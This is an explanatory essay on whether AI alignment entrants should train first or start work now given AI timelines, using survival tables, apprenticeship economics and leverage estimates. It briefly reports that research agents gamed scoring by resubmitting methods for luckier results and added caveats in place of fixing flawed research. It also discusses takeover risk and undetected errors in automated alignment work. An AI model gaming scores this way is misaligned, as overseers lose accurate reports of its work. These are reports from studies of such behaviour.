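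For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on one of the ten faults, and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processor, while the researchers were paid $150.

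The contest favored the agents, because they could keep improving their ideas while the researchers submitted theirs without seeing how they performed. Luck also inflated the agents' result, which was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But the study also found that agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better, over 30 runs, than agents that chose their own direction, which should worry an entrant who hopes to supply ideas.

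Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the same model and got a very different result. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble what it was built for. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors to answer each question. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. One scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

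The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents were worse at deciding what to do. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing the research.

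Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with an OpenAI model, which failed in much the same way. The results from Opus 4.8 may not hold for long, and the team plans further tests with newer models.

Together the two studies suggest that a lack of good ways to score results currently limits automated alignment research more than a lack of engineering skill does. Agents can make hundreds of attempts at a problem when a test shows whether they are improving, but someone still has to decide what to test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors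 that neither people nor AI notice, and a company might then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but they warned that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

An entrant who can spot such errors could be very useful, but people usually build this skill by doing research, including the routine parts that agents now do well.

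### Who would still train a beginner

*Training in the Age of AI*, by the economists Garicano and Rayo (2025), models this problem for careers in general. It starts from the fact that juniors often do menial work in exchange for training. A trainee lawyer, for example, reviews documents for less than the work is worth and learns from a senior lawyer in return. AI can now do much of the document review, so the junior has less to offer. But AI can also make a fully trained lawyer more productive, which gives the junior more to learn and makes the later stages of training more valuable to the firm. Rayo describes the outcome as a race between these two effects in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026).

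The model's main result is that training juniors is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if a trained expert using AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone. Another version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares the expert with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Neither version compares the expert with an ordinary beginner, who may be far worse than AI.

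A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose that a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time, and that both the trainee and the expert discount future income at a rate of r per year. The expert has to keep some knowledge back, or the trainee would leave at once. But the expert must also teach fast enough to make staying worthwhile, which means the trainee's output has to grow at rate r until it reaches the expert's level, X, after T years.

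```
trainee's output after t years     = X × e^(−r(T − t))
expert's gain, in today's value    = T × X × e^(−rT)
gain is largest when T = 1/r, so the trainee starts at X/e
```

At a rate of 10%, training lasts ten years, and the expert teaches the trainee enough at the outset to produce 37% of an expert's output. If AI alone produces less than that, it cannot do the work the trainee does in exchange for training, and the bargain is unchanged. If AI produces half as much as the expert, the ratio of the expert's output to AI's is 2, training shrinks to 6.9 years and the expert's gain falls by about 6%. At a ratio of 1.2, training lasts under two years and the gain falls by 59%, unless AI has also raised the expert's own output. The expert therefore loses little when the ratio drops just below e, but further advances in AI then start to weaken the reason for taking on juniors.

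The model assumes that trainees have no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so they can only offer their labour in exchange for training. This assumption fits alignment poorly, because donors and companies often pay for the training. MATS, for example, gives fellows $1,250 a week, housing support and money for computing. Mentors may also teach because they want the field to grow, a motive that the model's profit calculation leaves out. Mentors cannot easily put a price on the results either, as a law firm can with billable hours.

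But mentors' time is still scarce. A mentor who used to take on a fellow partly for help with experiments can now get some of that help from an agent at $4 an hour. The model's logic therefore applies to the exchange of mentoring for help, even when a donor pays the fellow's stipend.

The simplified calculation also assumes that the career continues indefinitely. Adding a yearly chance that it ends has the same effect as discounting later income more heavily. If that chance is 10%, the effective discount rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the most profitable length of training falls from ten years to five. Short timelines would therefore make long apprenticeships less attractive both to entrants and to the people offering them, even if AI took none of the junior work.

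### Redrawing the curve

AI assistance could shorten the learning phase. An agent that repairs a computing environment in minutes saves a beginner days, and one that explains a paper may save a week of textbook study. None of the fellowship figures isolates this effect, so an entrant has no good basis for lowering their estimate of the training lag by a particular amount.

The same help may raise an engineer's output at first and lower it later. Suppose AI doubles the output of the engineer in the table for two years, then takes over so much of the work that the engineer adds only a quarter of a productive year in each later year. The engineer's three-year total rises from 2.3 to 2.85 productive years, but the six-year total falls from 5.3 to 3.6. Someone who expects the end point within three years therefore gains from the change, while someone planning for six would do better to use the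 early years to learn work that agents do badly.

Directing agents could instead help an entrant reach the lead's level of output sooner. If the lead's output in the table came two years earlier, the lead would overtake the engineer in year four instead of year eight. How realistic this is depends on whether people can learn research judgement faster by supervising many automated projects than by doing a few themselves. Kellogg Insight reports that Rayo advises students to learn principles that apply across many kinds of work, because these help people direct AI and judge its output. In alignment, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that human direction adds little where a good test already exists. The more promising work for a would-be lead is therefore designing tests for faults that nobody can yet measure, and checking whether a high score reflects safer behaviour.

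Whether to lower the curve for tasks that AI takes over depends on the chosen end point. An entrant who counts years until AI can do all AI research should lower it only for tasks that AI takes over before then. Someone who counts years until AI can do their own job has already included that loss in the end point, so lowering the curve as well would subtract it twice.

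## Calculating whether training repays the time it takes

An entrant can use a survival table and a productivity curve to estimate how much useful work to expect. They multiply each year's output by the probability that the end point has not arrived by the end of that year, then add up the results.

```
expected output = S(1) × Q(1) + S(2) × Q(2) + S(3) × Q(3) + ...

S(t) = probability that the end point has not arrived by the end of year t
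Q(t) = output in year t, in productive years, if it has not arrived
```

This slightly understates every plan, because it gives no credit for work done in the year that AI arrives.

Including the survival probabilities delays the point at which the invented research lead's total overtakes the invented engineer's. With no end point, this happened in the eighth year. Suppose instead that both start in January 2027 and accept the equal mix of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts. Over the same eight years, the engineer can expect 4.9 productive years and the lead only 4.3, because the lead's best years come when there is only about an even chance that the end point is still ahead. If both stay at their eighth-year output, the lead's expected total overtakes the engineer's in the tenth year, when the lead reaches 6.0 productive years and the engineer 5.7.

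To decide whether a period of training is worth the time, a new researcher can do this sum twice, once for starting work now and once for training first. The break-even multiplier is the factor by which training must raise output in every later year to make the two totals equal.

### What a delay costs

The sum becomes much simpler if the hazard rate is constant. If M is the median number of years until the end point, the probability of getting through t years is 2^(−t/M), which is a half after M years and a quarter after twice as long. Suppose that training delays a whole career by D years and changes nothing else. Work planned for year t now happens in year t + D, and its survival probability is:

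```
2^(−(t + D)/M) = 2^(−t/M) × 2^(−D/M)
```

The delay therefore multiplies each year's expected output by 2^(−D/M), whatever the shape of the productivity curve. To make up for this, training has to raise output by a factor of 2^(D/M).

| Median years to the end point | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay | Five-year delay if the end point is certain to come at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
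| 3 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 3.2 | Cannot break even |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 2.0 | Cannot break even |
| 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last column subtracts training time from the median and assumes the same output every year. By this calculation, training must achieve far more to repay the time it takes, because starting later before a fixed deadline removes years from the end of a career. If output grows with experience, those are the most productive years, and the loss is even larger than the column shows.

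With a constant hazard rate, someone who finishes a five-year course before AI arrives still has a median of M years ahead, the same as on the first day. The only drawback of the delay is the chance that AI arrives during the course.

Calculating the expected value of a project whose benefits all come at once requires only one survival probability, the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He used to believe there wasn't enough time to write another one.

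For a whole career, an entrant can use the table with any forecaster's median. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin takes March 2031 as the median date for the full automation of AI research, based on Greenblatt's forecasts. This date is a little over four years after January 2027, so a five-year delay would need a multiplier of about 2.3. The multiplier falls to about 2 after removing the original forecast's chance that the milestone would arrive before 2027.

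### The cost of one year in a policy career

Four years before proposing his master's degree example, Levin had an online exchange with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours about how much a delay reduces a career's impact. The exchange began with a footnote in Levin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022). "EAs" are effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their careers and money. Levin estimated that starting a policy career a year late reduces its lifetime impact by 10% to 20%. He assumed that advanced AI was about 20 years away and that a person would get about four promotions before then, each roughly tripling their impact.

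One way to reproduce his estimate is to give each of the five job levels four years, with a yearly impact of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 484. If AI arrives on schedule, a late start removes one year at the top level, which is 81/484, or 17%, of the total impact. Levin noted that careers in technical safety research may depend less on their last years, in which case a delay would reduce their impact by less.

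Todd replied two days later that the estimate held only if AI was certain to arrive in 20 years. Most people who say 20 years mean it as a median, which leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later, when the person would be at their most influential. He suggested modelling AI's arrival as a constant yearly risk. With a 5% yearly risk and productivity that grew by 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, he found that a one-year delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised later productivity by about 7%, or helped someone find a path that was 7% better, which he thought might be quite achievable.

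The constant-hazard formula alone gives a loss of 5%. A fixed retirement date would explain the rest, because starting a year late then also removes a year from the end of the career. With 41 working years, Todd's assumptions do give 6.6%. His hazard rate also implies a median of about 13.5 years, much shorter than Levin's 20. A rate of 3.5% a year matches Levin's median and gives a loss of about 5.7% over the same 41-year career. Replacing the deadline with a hazard rate reduces the loss from a year's delay to about a third of the original 17%.

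Levin welcomed the correction but doubted that the risk was the same every year. He thought the conventional view in 2022 was that the risk would stay low for about a decade and then rise. Todd changed the hazard rate in his model to 2% for ten years and 7% afterwards, and the loss from a one-year delay rose to 8%.

Lowering the risk for the next ten years increases the loss from waiting, because a delay also moves every later year of work. Work planned for year 20 now happens in year 21, and the person loses it if AI arrives in between. In general, the proportion of work lost to a one-year delay is the average hazard rate over the career, with each year weighted by its expected output. For someone who does most of their work late, the later hazard rates therefore matter most. If those rates are lower than today's, a delay reduces their output by less than a constant-rate calculation based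 on the next few years would suggest.

### Lawsen's six-year delay

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation for doctorates in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He used a Metaculus question on AGI with a median forecast of July 2027. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years from when he was writing, and a 9% chance that AI had already met the question's conditions. Lawsen excluded that 9% and divided 41 by 91 to get 45%. If work after AGI is worthless, delaying a career by six years would leave it with 45% of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made the person slightly more than twice as effective.

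This method uses only the chance that AGI does not arrive during the delay. It gives the right answer if the hazard rate is constant, but Lawsen's other figures imply that the rate falls. The forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by August 2024 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. Assuming a constant rate between each date and the next, someone with steady output could expect 9.4 years of work before 2050 by starting at once, or 5.3 by starting six years later. The delayed career has 56% of the value of the immediate one, so the break-even multiplier falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

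Lawsen did not trust the forecast enough to take either version literally. He thought the distribution should be flatter because such predictions are unreliable, which makes planning for a single date even less sensible. But he acknowledged that a flatter distribution can put more weight on very early arrival, which makes delay more harmful.

He also thought that a PhD was not simply a six-year delay, because students do some research and people who skip the degree still have to learn the basics. Replying to a critic, Lawsen argued that a PhD is closer to cutting out a person's most junior years of work than to delaying every year of it.

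The break-even multiplier can be much lower if training lets a graduate skip the slow start. Take an entrant who produces 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 productive years in the first four years and one a year after that. With a constant hazard rate and a median of five years until advanced AI arrives, starting at once gives an expected 4.7 productive years. A five-year course followed by the same slow start gives 2.3, so the break-even multiplier is 2.0. If the graduate begins at full output, the expected total rises to 3.4 and the multiplier falls to 1.4. With a median of three years, beginning at full output lowers the multiplier from 3.2 to 1.8.

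One commenter objected that Lawsen had not established the claim in his title. They argued that fewer people should do PhDs as timelines shorten, because only those unusually well suited to one would gain enough. Another agreed that moving the median forecast from 25 years to 20 would make little difference, but thought the probability of AI within ten years could matter a great deal.

The constant-hazard formula supports both of them. When the median falls from 25 years to 20, the multiplier for a five-year delay rises only from 1.15 to 1.19, but when it falls from ten years to five, the multiplier rises from 1.4 to 2.0. Lawsen's main argument was that personal fit changes the value of a PhD far more than timelines do. A PhD that would triple someone's productivity is worth doing if the median is more than about 3.2 years away. If the gain would be only 20%, the median would have to be more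 than 19 years away. His title was therefore reasonable advice for people with long timelines, or for those who would gain a great deal or almost nothing from the degree. It doesn't hold for someone with a median of about five years who expects a PhD to double their output, because a small change in the forecast could change the decision.

### Five years of training on Kokotajlo's forecast

Someone in January 2027 is choosing between steady work and a five-year course. The survival probabilities come from Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, filled in year by year as before. The first calculation stops at the end of 2036.

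```
start at once:     81 + 72 + 61 + 52 + 44 + 37 + 33 + 30 + 27 + 24 = 461%, or 4.6 years
train until 2032:                           37 + 33 + 30 + 27 + 24 = 151%, or 1.5 years

break-even multiplier = 4.61 / 1.51 = 3.1
```

These percentages still include the chance that AI arrives before 2027, but removing it would raise both totals by the same proportion, so the multiplier would stay the same.

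The calculation leaves out the years after 2036, although Kokotajlo gave a 24% chance that AI would arrive later. According to Forethought, he also gave a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away, or roughly after 2050. If the chance that AI has not yet arrived falls from 24% to 10% at a constant rate between the end of 2036 and the end of 2050, the hazard rate is about 6% a year and those years add 2.2 expected years of work. At the same rate, someone who works until 2060 gains another 0.7, for a total of about three extra years. These years are the same under both plans, because training ends long before 2037.

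```
start at once:     4.6 + 2.9 = 7.5 years
train until 2032:  1.5 + 2.9 = 4.4 years

break-even multiplier = 7.5 / 4.4 = 1.7
```

The late tail matters so much because it provides two-thirds of the expected output of someone who trains first, but less than 40% of the expected output of someone who starts at once. If the tail contributed half as many years, the break-even multiplier would be 2.0. In January 2027, a worker can expect 8.2 years before the end point or retirement in 2060. If advanced AI still has not arrived by January 2032, a new graduate can expect 10 years, because five years without it are evidence that it will come late.

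Including the tail also assumes that the benefit of training lasts. Levin's example of a two-year master's degree assumes instead that the degree stops affecting a person's impact after 2036, because the rest of their record matters more by then. In that case, the later years add the same output to both plans, so they don't help make up for the time spent training. The five-year course would then have to triple the person's output before 2037.

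The table gives multipliers for both assumptions. For Ord's forecast, it uses his median of 2038 and the 10% chance he gave that transformative AI was more than 100 years away, with a constant hazard rate in between.

| Forecast | Two years of training, benefit ends after 2036 | Two years, benefit lasts until 2060 | Five years of training, benefit ends after 2036 | Five years, benefit lasts until 2060 |
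|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Equal mix | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Ord | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Whether a five-year course repays its time depends more on how long the benefit lasts than on whose forecast the entrant accepts. An entrant who agrees with Kokotajlo but expects a permanent benefit needs a smaller gain from the course than one who agrees with Ord but expects the benefit to fade after 2036.

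The table also helps explain one of Levin's results. The master's degree in his example exactly broke even when he subtracted from the median, but came out narrowly better when he used a distribution over four-year periods. The equal mix has nearly the same median as his example and gives an unrounded multiplier of 1.39, so the degree's 40% gain is just enough to make up for the time it takes, though it is not enough on Kokotajlo's forecast.

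More recent forecasts may change these figures. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, have forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. The multiplier their forecasts imply is therefore somewhat too high for an entrant who expects governments or companies to slow AI down.

The group's November forecast gives a higher chance of arrival in 2027. This doesn't change the multiplier if the later hazard rates stay the same, because it reduces the expected output of both plans by the same proportion. But anyone who accepts that forecast would probably also expect a higher risk from 2028 to 2031, when one person would be working and the other still training. If the hazard rate rises to 30% in each of those four years and the later rates stay the same, the five-year multiplier increases from 1.7 to 2.2, provided the benefit lasts.

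### Two simpler methods

Some entrants prefer to compare a few scenarios instead of adding up every year. The first-year student who weighed short timelines against medium ones found that rushing into research was better only if the chance of short timelines was above 91%. To see how far that threshold depends on the 50 units that the student assigned to education if timelines are medium, replace 50 with X and leave the other payoffs the same. Rushing is then better when the chance of short timelines is above:

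```
(X − 2) / (X + 3)
```

| Assumed payoff of education if timelines are medium | Chance of short timelines above which rushing is better |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 25 | 82% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 4 | 29% |

The other payoffs matter much less. The student gave rushing a payoff of 5 units if timelines were short but only 2 if they were medium. This is strange for a measure of output, since having more time cannot undo work already done. But raising the 2 to 5 lowers the threshold only from 91% to 90%.

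Suppose that medium timelines mean AI arrives in exactly 15 years, and that education takes five. Someone who rushes then works for 15 years, and someone who trains works for ten. If education is worth 50 units and rushing 2, each year of trained work must be worth 37.5 years of untrained work. If training only tripled output, education would be worth 4 units instead of 50. If short and medium timelines were equally likely, the choice would then reverse, because rushing would have an expected value of 3.5 units and education 2.

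Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, proposed a different method. Kidd, of the MATS fellowship, was worried about people who came to believe in short timelines and dropped everything for urgent research before they had the skills to contribute much. He asked them to write down how likely they thought AGI was in each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They should then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest score. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the largest value.)

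This makes people think about what they would do if AI came late, which someone alarmed by recent news may neglect. But the rule scores each plan only in the scenario it was made for. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. Plan A is the best plan for early arrival and nearly as good if AI comes late, while plan B is useful only if AI comes late.

| | Impact if AI comes early | Impact if AI comes late | Score under Kidd's rule | Expected impact |
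|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 9 | 50% × 10 = 5 | 9.5 |
| Plan B | 0 | 12 | 50% × 12 = 6 | 6 |

Someone following the rule would choose B, although A has a much higher expected impact. They would compare A's 10 units with B's 12 and ignore the 9 units that A would produce if AI came late.

Kidd partly anticipated this. The "~" in his title means "approximately", and he suggested combining parts of different plans, noting that some urgent research might also prepare people for longer timelines. But he recommended combining plans mainly to risk-averse people. In the example, even someone who cares only about the average result should choose A.

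Kidd's rule works well when each plan achieves almost nothing outside its own scenario. With the student's payoffs, it gives the same 91% threshold as the full calculation, because rushing is worth only 2 units if timelines are medium and education is worth nothing if they are short. In other cases, an entrant can correct the rule by estimating the impact of every plan at every date, which for three plans and three dates means nine estimates instead of three.

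The result also depends on the dates chosen. One reader, who expected AGI within five years, thought Kidd's dates would mislead people and proposed 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that anyone could substitute other years. Someone starting in January 2027 would need to, since the earliest of Kidd's dates would allow less than a year of work. A single late date also has to represent the whole tail of the forecast. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the choice of that date determines whether five years of training requires a threefold gain to be worthwhile.

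Other readers pointed out that people can change plans. Someone who follows a plan that assumes one date may learn little about whether the date is right, or about how good they would be at other work. One reader suggested comparing sequences of plans instead, such as following a short-timelines plan until 2027 and revising it if AGI has not arrived. Suppose someone could start with plan A, switch to plan B once the early date had passed, and still achieve 11 units if AI came late. Their expected impact would be 10.5 units, more than from following either plan throughout.

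Another reader used a rule from a mathematical puzzle about choosing the best of several candidates seen one at a time. The rule is to spend the first 37% of the available time exploring, then commit to the next option that beats everything seen so far. With a median of 15 years, this reader had five or six years to explore. Counting earlier work as a software engineer as exploration left about three years, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The expected-output formula doesn't require deciding which past years count as exploration, because it counts only future work. Past years affect the result only through how productive they have made the person.

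## Weighting the years by how much they matter

The expected-output formula gives every year before the end point the same value. But a year of work in 2027 could be worth two or three times as much as a year in 2034, or it could be worth less, and this can change whether it is better to train first or start work immediately.

### Why an early year might count for more

Few people work on the problem now. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* gives this as a reason why anyone able to help can probably do more good by working on it than on something else. If advanced AI takes until 2040, governments and companies will have had time to hire people and fix the more obvious faults, so one extra researcher will change less.

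Work that prepares for AI arriving soon is also easier to target. Levin, drawing on Greenblatt's arguments, points out that if AI arrives soon, people probably already know which companies and countries will build it, roughly how it will work and which politicians will be in office. Someone preparing for 2040 has to guess all of this. Both arguments are about leverage, which is how much a fixed amount of work changes the outcome if advanced AI arrives at a given time.

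Some years may also matter more because they contain more of the decisions that determine how AI turns out. Levin calls a period's share of these decisions, weighted by their effect on the future, its "decision importance". Unlike leverage, it can be higher in later years, because people may make many of the big decisions after AI passes a milestone such as automating AI research.

An entrant can include both in the earlier sum by replacing each survival probability with a weight:

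```
weighted output = W(1) × Q(1) + W(2) × Q(2) + W(3) × Q(3) + ...

W(t) = decision importance of year t × leverage in year t
Q(t) = output in year t, in productive years
```

Decision importance already reflects when AI is likely to arrive, so multiplying it by the survival probabilities would count the same risk twice.

### Levin's master's degree with weighted years

Levin's two-year master's raises output by 40% from 2029 to 2036. It tied with entering the field directly when the comparison used the median arrival date for advanced AI, and came out barely ahead when it used a distribution of arrival dates.

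Levin next used a split of decision importance that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation, with 15% before 2029 and 40% after 2036. He then assumed that work before 2029 had three times as much leverage as work from 2029 to 2036, and that work after 2036 had a third as much as work in that middle period. The last row below shows importance multiplied by leverage, rescaled to 100. The final two columns show each plan's total score, assuming that someone who starts at once has the same output every year.

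| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Start at once | Degree first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 103 |
| Decision importance × leverage | 44 | 24 | 19 | 13 | 100 | 74 |

In the first row, a student who takes the degree loses the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036, which is 18, for a net gain of three points. In the second row, the student loses 44 points and gains 17, for a net loss of 27.

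The answer therefore depends on the threefold multiplier, and Levin says his leverage figures could be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. He thought the arguments for a higher ratio were about as good as those for a lower one.

The result would hold at a much lower ratio. Before any adjustment for leverage, the degree gains 18 points and loses 15, so it is a net loss if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times (18/15) the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036. To break even, the degree would have to raise output by 67% at a ratio of 2, and double it at Levin's ratio of 3.

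Other assumptions also change this threshold, though it stays below 3 in each case here. *Timelines to what?* came out in June 2026, so some of the 15% presumably belonged to the rest of that year, before either plan begins. If the 15% is spread evenly up to the end of 2028, about 12 percentage points fall in the two years of the degree, and the threshold rises to 1.5. On the original figures, the threshold would be about 1.6 if the degree's benefit were permanent and work after 2036 had a third of the leverage of work just before it. With no reduction in leverage after 2036, it would be 2.3.

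A different view of the dates could lower the threshold instead. If an entrant who accepts the forecasts of November 2026 moves ten points of decision importance from the years after 2036 to those before 2029, the degree gives up 25 points and gains 18, a net loss even if leverage is the same in every year.

In the model, work also counts only toward decisions made in the same period. A method developed in 2028 for checking AI systems might influence a company's choice in 2031, and allowing for this would favour an early start. However, Levin notes that a master's is fairly flexible, because it remains useful if advanced AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed at a distant date is riskier, because researchers have to guess how AI will be built by then.

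### Can neglect alone explain a threefold difference?

Some rough figures for how fast returns diminish make it possible to test Levin's multiplier. Todd, in *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, recalled that leaders in the effective altruism community, when surveyed, typically thought ten times the resources would produce about three times the impact. If that relationship holds at every size, it determines how much one more person adds:

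```
total impact              grows as  resources^0.48     (10^0.48 = 3)
value of one more person  falls as  resources^(−0.52)
```

In a field ten times as large, one more person would therefore add only 30% as much as one more person adds today. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. Eight years at those rates would make a field 2.1 to 6 times as large, so a person's work in 2027 would be worth 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the same work in 2035.

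The field would have to grow about eightfold to produce a ratio of 3 this way, so Levin's multiplier depends partly on his other argument, that early work is easier to aim. A ratio of 1.2 requires the field to grow by only 42%, which would take between one and a half and four years at those growth rates.

The evidence for these inputs is weak. Todd was recalling opinions about effective altruism as a whole, and another participant in the discussion doubted that returns fell so quickly. Alignment research may have grown faster than the wider community, which would strengthen the case for early work. Growth can also help each person achieve more, for example by providing better tools and more experienced colleagues, though Todd suspected that larger groups find it harder to coordinate.

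### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

In their Forethought note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill ask how much a given effort would achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each date is. They also account for how good the future would be if people did keep control of AI, which Levin's model leaves out.

```
impact on takeover = reduction in the risk of AI takeover
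                     × value of a future without takeover
```

Reducing takeover risk by a percentage point is worth more if the world that follows would be good. Taylor and MacAskill rate that world's value from 0 (a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). They assume that nearly all of this value depends on avoiding a few large failures, so they multiply the chances of avoiding each one. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

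| | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People think their values through well and manage to cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
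| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The two disagree by a factor of about three to five on the final value, mainly over whether people with good enough values will hold power, but both give 2035 the highest value. On short timelines, they worry about sudden progress that lets a small group seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in the United States, if it dominates AI, at 22% for the 2027 date and 10% for the 2035 date. On long timelines, they worry more about authoritarian control. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI at 95%, 80% and 50% for the three dates.

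Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. The correction narrows 2035's lead over 2045 but doesn't change her ranking.

By Taylor's estimates, someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario; by MacAskill's, the threshold is 54%. Both find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because money is hard to spend well when there is little time to start projects or train people. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour dates around 2045, when they think people are more likely to have avoided a takeover.

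They have little confidence in the numbers. They first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but after the exercise they thought they could easily rank short timelines first if they repeated it on another day. The more durable point is that a large reduction in risk can be worth less than a smaller one if it leads to a worse world.

Applying their correction to Levin's degree means dividing the leverage ratio by 1.29 or 1.54. Suppose one person's work would reduce takeover risk three times as much if AI arrived early. The ratio then falls from 3 to 2.3 or 1.9, and the degree is still the worse choice. If the two dates differ only in how much the field has grown, the correction reduces a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5 to about 1 to 2, and the degree could be the better choice.

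The argument for short timelines is strongest for people who can do useful work today, so it may not apply to every entrant. Levin's example assumes full output from the first day. With a leverage ratio of 3, 2027 and 2028 are together worth 45 points, before rescaling, to someone at full output. A beginner who averages 40% of full output in those years gets 18 points, the same as the degree would add later if the graduate began at full output. The hypothetical engineer from the earlier table averages 65%, which gives 29 points and favours starting at once. However urgent the period is, someone who would spend most of it learning gives up much less by studying for a degree.

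### Greenblatt and Ord on slow work

Greenblatt thinks most of the available labour, weighted by quality, should focus on short timelines. He gives three arguments besides the ones Levin borrowed. He expects short timelines to be riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more when the risk is high. He also expects people to think more clearly about a concrete, near problem than a remote one. Finally, he thinks work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

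If that last claim is right, an entrant who prepares for early AI loses little if it arrives later. One reader doubted the claim because AI companies have used the expectation of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward. High risk also doesn't guarantee high leverage, since there may be too little time left to change the outcome. The objection Greenblatt took most seriously was that much more effort should go into improving the future beyond preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. Forethought holds a similar view of that work, but Greenblatt was unconvinced by both parts.

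Ord thinks the community working on advanced AI underrates projects that take five years or more, such as founding organisations, building research fields and completing PhDs. In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he gave the example of a new book of his own, which would have a one-in-five chance of coming too late and so keep 80% of its expected value. He guessed that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

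Ord accepts in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) that early work has the advantages of being more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. But he objects to telling everyone to choose projects with quick results. He said that the risk of being too late might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but the project would still be the better choice if it otherwise had 10 or 100 times the impact.

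Leverage raises the bar for such a project without putting it out of reach. If work that pays off now has three times the leverage of work that pays off in five years, the slow project has to be this many times better:

```
20% chance of being too late:  3 / 0.8 = 3.75
50% chance of being too late:  3 / 0.5 = 6
```

A project with ten times the impact passes both tests, but one with twice the impact fails both. If the leverage ratio is only 1.2, the requirements fall to 1.5 and 2.4, and the project with twice the impact passes the first test. The dispute between Greenblatt and Ord therefore depends heavily on how often people have a slow option that is many times better than their fast one.

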